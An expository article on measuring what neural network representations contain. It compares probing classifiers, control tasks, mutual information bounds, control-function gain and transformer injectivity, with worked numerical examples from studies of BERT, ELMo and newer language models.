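# Mutual information and V-information as measures of what a neural representation contains

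## What it means to ask what a representation contains

Mutual information and V-information measure how much a neural network's internal vectors reveal about some property of its input. Mutual information comes from communication theory and counts all the information the vectors carry about the property, however hard it is to extract. V-information, a variant introduced in 2020, counts only what a specified, limited set of models can extract. Researchers adopted both because the older method, training a classifier on the vectors and reporting its accuracy, gives results that are hard to interpret.

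A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer then computes a new vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. A token's vector at a given layer is its *representation* at that layer, or $R$ for short. Nobody can tell what $R$ contains by looking at the numbers, but people can choose a *property*, $Y$, for which they have labels, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, and ask whether $Y$ can be inferred from $R$. This question is sometimes practical. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) mentions models whose vectors may carry a speaker's identity, which matters for privacy.

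### How a probing experiment runs

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a typical case. Earlier researchers had trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and wanted to know whether these networks represent tense. The experimenter freezes the network's weights, runs a set of sentences through it, and stores the vector for each sentence with a label for the tense of its main verb, past or present. The experimenter then trains a new classifier, the *probe*, on most of these pairs and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts tense well, researchers usually conclude that the network encodes tense.

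The simplest common probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates plus a constant for each possible label, then turns these sums into probabilities with the softmax function. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more layers of non-linear units before these sums, so its boundaries between labels can be curved.

Researchers still routinely use the method on much larger models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier that, after some preprocessing, uses the vectors at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to separate true from false statements with 94% accuracy.

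Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the score of a probing experiment as a function of the probe, the dataset used to train and test the probe, the network under study, and the dataset used to train the network. Most problems with probing arise because readers tend to credit the score to the network alone.

### Entropy, mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Information theory offers a way to state the question without mentioning a classifier. It starts from uncertainty. The *entropy* of the property is

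$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of label $y$. The base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits; the natural logarithm gives it in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If half the tokens in a corpus are nouns and half are verbs, the entropy is 1 bit. With nine nouns to every verb it falls to 0.47 bits, because the guess "noun" is usually right.

The *conditional entropy* $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty left once one has seen the representation, and *mutual information* is the drop from one to the other:

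$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

Suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common and that $R$ is a single number, positive for half the tokens and negative for the rest. Suppose also that 90% of the tokens with a positive number are nouns and 90% of those with a negative number are verbs. The conditional entropy of the part of speech given $R$ is then 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It would be 0 bits if the sign were unrelated to the part of speech, and 1 bit if the sign determined it.

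In practice nobody has the true probabilities $p$. An experimenter has a predictor $q$, and can measure its *cross-entropy*, the average negative log-probability that it gives to the true label:

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(y \mid r)\right].$$

An overcautious predictor that puts only 70% on the likelier label in this example has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits. The excess over the true conditional entropy, 0.17 bits, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true probabilities and the predictor's,

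$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

averaged over the values of $R$. It is never negative, so cross-entropy never falls below the true conditional entropy. Anyone who took the overcautious predictor at its word would put the mutual information at 0.36 bits and miss a third of it.

The last tool is the *data-processing inequality*. If one computes $Z$ from $R$ without another look at the input, then

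$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;R).$$

Doubling the number in the example leaves the information at 0.53 bits. Flipping its sign at random one time in ten lowers the information to 0.32 bits, and no operation on the number can raise it above 0.53. Since each layer of a network works only on the output of the layer before, the vectors of a layer taken together can never contain more information about $Y$ than the raw sentence did. (The vector of a single token can gain information, because the layers mix in its neighbours.) Mutual information therefore cannot express the common intuition that a network makes a property clearer in later layers, whereas V-information can, because a limited reader may extract more information about $Y$ from a later layer than from an earlier one.

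### Why a probe's score is hard to read

A probe is trained, so anything that affects its training can affect its score. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularisation, the optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unbalanced labels and the split into training and test data as such factors. The random starting weights also matter. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, saw accuracy vary by up to about 8 points between training runs of the same classifier. They also point out that one representation may do best with a linear probe and another with an MLP, in which case the choice of probe can decide which representation looks better.

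The amount of data used to train the probe has a similar effect. Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared a trained network with one whose context-mixing layers were untrained. Probes on the two networks tagged parts of speech with almost the same accuracy, and the probe on the trained network was clearly more accurate only when the probes had less training data.

The untrained network's strong performance suggests that the probe may be learning the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a vector preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They devised a test for this.

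A *control task* keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but replaces the real labelling with an arbitrary one. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. All occurrences of "dog" might be labelled as adverbs, for example. Because these labels follow no linguistic pattern, a probe has to identify the word and recall its tag. For dependency edges, where the real task is to link each word to the word that governs it grammatically, they assigned each word type one of three behaviours: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

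These figures are in per cent and percentage points, and come from experiments on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
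| Part of speech, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 percentage points on part-of-speech tagging, and it can memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo contains. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, switches off random units during training, but it made the MLP slightly less selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy.

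Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe predicts part of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it, since knowing the word makes its part of speech much easier to predict.

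In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to choosing probes by selectivity. They note that a lookup table solves a control task as well as anything can, so choosing by selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

A further objection is that success on random labels does not depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gives the labelling task to the language model as a prompt, with no separate classifier on the vectors. The method reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. A control task can be learned only if word identity is recoverable from the representation,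 so selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation. It is a good way to detect a probe that memorises, but it does not isolate what the vector holds.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This is somewhat too generous, because a control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates. Belinkov adds that random labels for word types suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of sentences.

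Recent work designs controls for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Selectivity is the difference between a probe's score on the real labels and its score on the control labels, where the score is the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). All 50 main probes had positive selectivity against the shuffled labels, with means of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position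 alone cannot explain their performance.

Another weakness of accuracy, whichever probe is used, is that it has no natural zero, because the score from guessing alone differs between properties. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT for several properties. The probe for named entities (whether a word belongs to the name of a person, a place and so on) scored 93.53%, and the probe for coarse part of speech scored 92.34%. Always guessing the most common label scores 86.09% on named entities, since most words belong to no name, but only 31.76% on part of speech. The named-entity probe therefore removed a little over half of the errors that guessing leaves, while the part-of-speech probe removed almost nine tenths.

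Always guessing the most common label is only the crudest baseline, since the words of the input may also reveal the label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier given only the text of a conversation did about as well as a set of published probes that infer the user's age, gender and education from a chatbot's internal vectors.

### Present, extractable, used

The phrase "the representation contains $Y$" can mean at least three things, which the probing literature has often conflated. It can mean that information about $Y$ is present, so that some decoder, with no limit on its power, could recover it. It can mean that a decoder of limited power can extract the information. Or it can mean that the network uses the information to produce its output.

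Information can be present in a representation without being extractable by a given probe. Let $R$ have two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $Y$ record whether the two signs agree. The mutual information between $R$ and $Y$ is 1 bit, the maximum possible. Yet a linear probe trained to minimise cross-entropy can do no better than assign probability 1/2 to each label, because each coordinate alone is independent of $Y$ and a weighted sum cannot capture whether the signs match. An MLP with a few hidden units can predict $Y$ perfectly. A similar gap appears in real networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

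Whether a network uses information is a separate question from whether its representation contains it. Ravichander and colleagues retrained their sentence networks on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For one of the networks, a probe still recovered tense with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that training started with. When training started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy for the same type of network dropped to 61.4%.

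Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the representation and measuring the effect on word prediction. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used from the vectors, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing. Deleting coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.12% to 61.92%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65%. A probe also predicted whether a word begins a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for guessing, but deleting that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues note that earlier layers may already have used it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much word-prediction accuracy fell after deletion.

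Newer models show the same gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign a value to a key, continue with hundreds of tokens of filler, and then ask for the value. When Qwen2.5-3B answered with a wrong candidate, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The paper calls the mutual information between the right answer and the last layer's vector "available", and the mutual information between the right answer and the model's choice "used". Because the model computes its choice from the vector, the data-processing inequality guarantees that used information cannot exceed available information. The prompts are artificial, and the paper does not claim that the same mechanism explains failures on ordinary documents.

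In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some directions both weighed heavily in the probe and strongly influenced the model's true-or-false answer. Deleting these changed the answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Deleting an equal number of directions that weighed heavily only in the probe changed it on 6%, and deleting random directions changed it on 1%.

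Alternatives to an ordinary probe include probe-free and probe-light measures. A *probe-free* measure fits no predictor of the property. For example, Zhou and Srikumar's method groups the labelled vectors into clusters and studies the distances between them. A *probe-light* measure, such as V-information, fits a predictor from a small family stated in advance and makes that family part of the definition. A low value then means that predictors in this family cannot extract the property, which is useful to know even when a stronger predictor could. Both kinds of measure use only $R$ and $Y$, so they bear on whether the property is present or extractable. Establishing that the network uses the property requires intervening in the network and checking whether its output changes.

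## Mutual information as the quantity a probe estimates

Pimentel and colleagues objected to selectivity because they see a probe as a tool for estimating the mutual information $I(Y;R)$ between the property and the representation. If they are right, researchers should use whichever probe predicts best, whether it is simple or complex. But the same reasoning also implies that almost every network would get the same score with perfect probes.

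### The bound

The bound follows from the gap between a probe's cross-entropy and the true conditional entropy. Multiplying and dividing by the probe's probabilities $q$ inside the logarithm brings out that gap:

$$
\begin{aligned}
H(Y \mid R) &= -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(y \mid r)\right] \\
&= -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(y \mid r)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid r)}{q(y \mid r)}\right] \\
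&= H_q(Y \mid R) - \varepsilon_R .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the averaged Kullback–Leibler divergence, or the probe's *excess* for short. Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R) + \varepsilon_R \;\ge\; H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R).$$

A probe's cross-entropy is never less than the conditional entropy of the label given the representation. The label entropy minus the probe's cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the label. The gap between this bound and the mutual information is exactly the probe's cross-entropy minus the conditional entropy.

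Suppose the labels have an entropy of 3.0 bits, and a probe on contextual vectors (vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence, like BERT's) reaches a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits. The vectors then carry at least 2.6 bits about the property. A bigger probe that reaches 0.3 bits raises this lower bound to 2.7. Neither $H(Y)$ nor $I(Y;R)$ depends on the probe, so a lower cross-entropy means a smaller excess over $H(Y \mid R)$ and a tighter bound, which is the full argument for using the best-scoring probe, however complex it is.

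"Best-scoring" must mean the lowest cross-entropy on examples outside the probe's training set. A large probe can memorise its training labels and bring its training cross-entropy close to zero, and the bound does not hold for training cross-entropy.

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the representation or has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe that learns the task better gives a better estimate. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

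$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \varepsilon_R.$$

A low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a low excess. For example, a perfect probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits on a representation that leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty. A probe with an excess of 0.3 bits has the same cross-entropy on a representation that leaves only 0.1 bits.

Each side is right about a different use of the mutual information estimate. For a single representation, a probe that learns the task well cannot raise the estimate above the true value, so its ability to learn the task is not a problem. But in a comparison of two representations, the one with the lower cross-entropy may only have had the better-fitted probe.

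### Control functions and the gain

BERT's vectors carry at least 2.6 of the 3.0 bits of information about part of speech, but the word alone might give nearly as much. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare the representation with a baseline, which they build with a *control function*. A control function $c$ replaces the representation $R$ with something computed from it, $B = c(R)$, whereas a control task replaces the labels. Their control functions map a token's contextual vector to the identity of the word, then look up a fixed word-type vector, which is the same for "love" in every sentence.

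The *gain* is the difference in mutual information:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;B) = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid R).$$

Since $B$ is a function of $R$, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the gain is never negative. The gain also equals the conditional mutual information $I(Y;R \mid B)$, meaning what $R$ adds for a reader who already knows $B$. By definition,

$$I(Y;R \mid B) = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid R, B).$$

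$B$ is a function of $R$, so knowing $B$ as well as $R$ adds no information about $Y$, and $H(Y \mid R,B) = H(Y \mid R)$. The right-hand side is then the gain.

The proof fails if the baseline holds something that the representation has lost. In general,

$$I(Y;R) - I(Y;B) = I(Y;R \mid B) - I(Y;B \mid R),$$

so a plain difference understates what the representation adds whenever the baseline also adds something to the representation.

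The decomposition applies to input text as well as labels. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) uses it to split the information a language model carries about its input into information about the current token and additional information about the preceding token once the current one is known. Across 47 models, those with a smaller share of information about the current token and a larger share about its local context tended to perform better.

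### How the estimated gain can go wrong

To estimate the gain, one trains a probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtracts their cross-entropies. With 0.4 bits on contextual vectors and 0.5 on word-type vectors, the estimate is 0.1 bits. The label entropy cancels, but the two excesses do not:

$$\mathcal{G} = \underbrace{H_q(Y \mid B) - H_q(Y \mid R)}_{\text{estimated gain}} + \varepsilon_R - \varepsilon_B .$$

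Suppose the true conditional entropies are 0.25 bits given the contextual vector and 0.45 bits given the word type, so that the true gain is 0.20. The estimate then depends on how well each probe happens to fit (all figures are in bits, with the excess in brackets):

| Quality of the probes | Contextual vectors | Word-type vectors | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both perfect | 0.25 (0) | 0.45 (0) | 0.20 |
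| Contextual probe somewhat worse | 0.40 (0.15) | 0.50 (0.05) | 0.10 |
| Contextual probe much worse | 0.55 (0.30) | 0.50 (0.05) | −0.05 |
| Word-type probe much worse | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.75 (0.30) | 0.45 |

The estimated gain can therefore be negative or more than twice the true gain, although the true gain is never negative. Unlike the estimate of $I(Y;R)$, it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. The true gain lies between the estimate minus $\varepsilon_B$ and the estimate plus $\varepsilon_R$, but nobody can measure either excess. The best one can do is train each probe separately to the lowest cross-entropy it can reach.

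Other quantities built from two estimates have the same weakness. Karim and colleagues define "routing efficiency" as the information a model uses divided by the information available in its last layer. They use a probe to get a lower bound on the available information, and the model's error rate to get a lower bound on the used information. The ratio of these two bounds can be higher or lower than the true routing efficiency.

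### What BERT adds in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues tested the method on multilingual BERT, using treebanks (collections of grammatically annotated sentences) in Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. In keeping with their argument, they used large probes. For each estimate, they trained 50 multi-layer perceptrons of varying size and depth, chose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and reported its cross-entropy on test data.

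One baseline used fastText word vectors, which had already been trained on large amounts of text. The other used one-hot vectors, which only identify each word, so the probe had to learn everything else about the word from its own training data. The experiment covered part of speech and dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word that governs it, such as "subject" or "object". The probe received the vectors of both words when predicting a dependency label.

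The figures below are in bits, and the percentages are shares of the label entropy.

| Task and language | Label entropy | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
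| Dependency labels, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Dependency labels, Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.50 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Dependency labels, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

On part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. The Marathi result comes from just 412 test words. On dependency labels, BERT beat fastText in every language, but its largest lead was 12%, in English, and its lead was below 5% in five languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is a poor property to use for studying contextual vectors, because most words are rarely ambiguous.

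The "at most 12%" is a share of the total label entropy, which makes the effect of context look small. The English word-type vectors leave 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the dependency label, and BERT's vectors leave 0.45. Context therefore removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains when only the word is known.

The estimates are also too rough to support fine comparisons. The true gain cannot be negative, so in Turkish the BERT probe's excess must be at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's, sampling error aside. If fastText gives each word its own vector, it identifies the word just as a one-hot vector does, so the two carry exactly the same information about part of speech. Yet in English the fastText probe reached 0.39 bits and the one-hot probe 0.64. The 0.25-bit difference is entirely estimation error, and it is larger than BERT's 0.16-bit gain over fastText. Against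 the one-hot baseline, BERT does better in all eleven languages, by 7 to 31% on part of speech.

### Control functions against control tasks

Zhu and Rudzicz asked whether the gain and Hewitt and Liang's selectivity really differ as ways of choosing a probe. They restated selectivity in terms of cross-entropy, as the probe's cross-entropy on the control task minus its cross-entropy on the real task. For a fixed representation, the entropies and mutual informations in this difference are the same whichever probe one uses. Only the excesses vary:

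$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{selectivity} &= \text{constant} + \varepsilon_{\text{control task}} - \varepsilon_R, \\
\text{estimated gain} &= \text{constant} + \varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_R .
\end{aligned}
$$

Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two criteria are equivalent when the controls are perfectly random. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels are not independent of it, because they depend on the word. This matters when comparing representations, but not when ranking probes on a single representation.

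The equations also show that selecting probes by either criterion favours probes that fit the control badly. Pimentel and colleagues avoid this problem by optimising the two probes separately before computing the gain.

Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings. They ranked the settings by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by gain, measured in cross-entropy. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 if they agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated) was close to zero in all three languages tested: 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy is about as low when the control stays the same, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. A better reading is that switching between accuracy and cross-entropy is enough on its own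 to change the ranking almost completely, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the two controls agree.

### The equal-information result

The most damaging objection to estimating mutual information comes from Pimentel and colleagues themselves. Assume that a network never gives the same vector to two different sentences, or to two positions in a sentence. Then one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence $S$. The vectors are a function of the sentence, and the sentence is a function of the vectors, so the data-processing inequality applies in both directions:

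$$I(Y;S) \;\ge\; I(Y;R_1,\dots,R_n) \;\ge\; I(Y;S),$$

where $R_1,\dots,R_n$ are the vectors of the sentence's $n$ tokens. The vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

The proof uses only one property of BERT, that its vectors are distinct. An untrained network, or one trained on an unrelated task, would hold the same amount of information if its vectors were also distinct. If a single token's vector also identifies the whole sentence, the true gain over word identity is $I(Y;S \mid W)$, where $W$ is the word. This is the information that context adds about, for example, a word's part of speech once the word is known. It is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, and does not depend on the network.

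If a probe gets a lower cross-entropy on a trained network than on an untrained one, and the mutual information is equal, the whole difference must lie in the excess. The method treats this term as error, but it reflects how hard the property is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. They warn that counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a perceptron with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can already approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. V-information addresses this by limiting which predictors the reader may use, and Bayesian mutual information by taking into account how much data the reader has seen.

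### Are the vectors really distinct?

Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption that different sentences get different vectors by arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors, so two sentences would be extraordinarily unlikely to share one. This shows that there are enough vectors for every sentence to have its own, but not that a network assigns them that way. A network that maps every sentence to zero has the same vectors available.

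Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a decoder-only transformer, with probability 1, gives a distinct last-token vector to every prompt up to its maximum length, both before and after training. Most current language models use this design. The proof treats the squared distance between the last-token vectors of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that gradient descent cannot move randomly initialised weights into the probability-zero set in any finite number of steps. The proof does not cover BERT, which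 is not a decoder-only model.

The proof treats vectors as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. Storing the weights of some models at 4 or 8 bits produced none either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) rounds the vectors themselves. If $m$ is the smallest distance between any two vectors and $d$ is the number of coordinates, rounding each coordinate to a grid with spacing below $m/\sqrt{d}$ cannot make any two vectors identical. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits gave 1,713 pairs of prompts identical vectors, mostly in the deeper layers.

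Some inputs are hard to tell apart at ordinary precision too. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if the effect of position fades with distance, repeating a sequence's last token changes the last-token vector by an arbitrarily small amount as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, the vectors for a string of about 50 ones and a string with an additional one differed by little more than the rounding error. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

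This does not contradict the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, because a distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it. The shrinking does not change the mutual information, which drops only when rounding makes the vectors identical. A reader with any noise in its measurements would become unable to tell them apart much earlier.

Some very long inputs must share a vector, because there are more possible inputs than vectors. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible sequences than this once the length exceeds about 3,900 tokens. Most of these sequences are gibberish, though, and it is safe to assume that the single sentences used in probing experiments have distinct vectors.

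A result about whole sequences may not hold for single tokens. In a decoder-only model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "love" gets the same vector at the start of "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", although it is a noun in one and a verb in the other. The vector contains exactly as much information about the word's part of speech as the text so far, which can be much less than the full sentence contains. Only the last token's vector, or all the vectors together, can identify the whole prompt. BERT attends in both directions, so every token's vector can depend on the full sentence once the layers have mixed in information from the other tokens.

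The inversion is feasible in practice given the vectors of all tokens at some layer. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until the network reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, the method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each. It needs the network's own weights, which an ordinary probe does not have. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the vectors determine the input and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

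### From hidden states to output scores

Information can be permanently lost where a network narrows its representation. A language model's last step is to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The few highest logits, which some companies let users see, contain far fewer numbers than the vector they are computed from. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives this reduction in three models that take both images and text. They showed each model computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, some blurred or noisy, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. They then trained non-linear probes to recover details of the scene from the hidden states (the vectors inside the network) and from the highest logits.

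For Qwen3-VL, these were the accuracies in per cent for properties of the object in question:

| Source of the prediction | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12 | 33 | 50 |
| Best hidden state | 83 | 100 | 89 |
| 2 highest logits | 16 | 40 | 59 |
| As many logits as the model has layers | 84 | 94 | 76 |
| 5 times as many | 83 | 74 | 83 |
| 15 times as many | 12 | 33 | 50 |

Two logits reveal little more than the answer. A few dozen reveal most of what the hidden states reveal about the object, including properties not mentioned in the question. They also reveal something about other objects in the scene. A probe on these logits predicted which colours appeared in the background with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 69% for a probe on the best hidden state.

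The probe's drop to chance in the last row cannot reflect a loss of information in the logits, because each larger set contains all the smaller ones. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that the probes overfit and that more data might help. In the bound, the excess has grown large enough to reduce the estimate to about zero.

The experiment shows that the highest logits leak details irrelevant to the answer, because a probe could not predict those details well on new images unless the logits contained information about them. It is weaker evidence that these logits carry about as much information as an equally large summary of the hidden states at every layer. That comparison relies on similar probe scores, which give only lower bounds on mutual information and can be similar even when the mutual information differs.

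## Why mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions

A probe gives only a lower bound on mutual information. An alternative is to compute the information directly from the vectors, but how hard this is depends on the variable paired with them.

When the other variable is a label with few values, the mutual information is small. With 17 part-of-speech tags, it cannot exceed $\log_2 17 = 4.09$ bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid R)$ is still hard to estimate because almost every vector occurs only once, so we cannot count how often each tag occurs with a given vector.

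The mutual information between a representation and its input, or between two layers, may be very large. A vector that identifies its sentence carries the sentence's whole entropy. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) estimates that an English sentence shares about 55 bits with its German translation alone. No estimator can guarantee values much larger than this from a realistic sample.

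### Shuffled labels that look fully informative

The most direct estimator divides the space of vectors into cells and counts the tags in each cell. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 tokens, each with a 768-number BERT vector and one of 17 equally common tags. Splitting each coordinate into two bins at its median gives $2^{768}$ cells, or about $10^{231}$. Two tokens share a cell only if they fall on the same side of all 768 medians, so practically every token is alone in its cell. The estimated probability of that token's tag given its cell is then 1, and the estimated conditional entropy is 0. The estimated mutual information is therefore the full entropy of the tags, 4.09 bits.

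Shuffling the tags at random among the tokens reduces the true mutual information to zero, but every token is still alone in its cell, so the estimate stays at 4.09 bits.

Using fewer cells only partly solves the problem. Binning only ten of the 768 coordinates gives 1,024 cells with about ten tokens each. Ten tokens cannot include all 17 tags, so the counts still understate the uncertainty about the tag, and the shuffled tags appear to share about 1.2 bits with the vectors. The estimate also ignores any information in the other 758 coordinates. Soft binning, which assigns each vector partly to several cells, is one attempt to improve this trade-off.

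A probe avoids this problem because the experimenter scores it on tokens outside its training set. Cell counts would fail on those tokens, since nearly every one would land in an empty cell. Predicting anything about a new vector requires an assumption about how the tags vary across the space. A linear probe relies on weighted sums of the coordinates separating the tags, while nearest-neighbour estimators rely on nearby vectors having similar tag probabilities.

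### Why distances stop working

A nearest-neighbour estimator measures how crowded the space is around each vector. If the $k$-th nearest of $N$ vectors lies at distance $\rho$, then about $k$ of them fall within a ball of that radius. The density there is roughly $k/(N V \rho^d)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $V$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. One can do this once with all tokens and once with only the $N_y$ tokens that have the same tag, whose $k$-th nearest neighbour lies at distance $\rho_y$. This gives

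$$I(Y;R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(r \mid y)}{p(r)}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{N}{N_y} + d\,\log_2\frac{\rho}{\rho_y}\right].$$

With 17 equally common tags, the first term is 4.09 bits. If a token's neighbours always share its tag, the two distances are equal and the estimate is 4.09 bits. The estimate falls to zero when the nearest neighbour with the same tag is about 0.4% farther away than the nearest neighbour of any tag (a factor of $17^{1/768}$). This 0.4% difference separates complete information from none, and a 1% error in one of the distances shifts a token's contribution by 11 bits.

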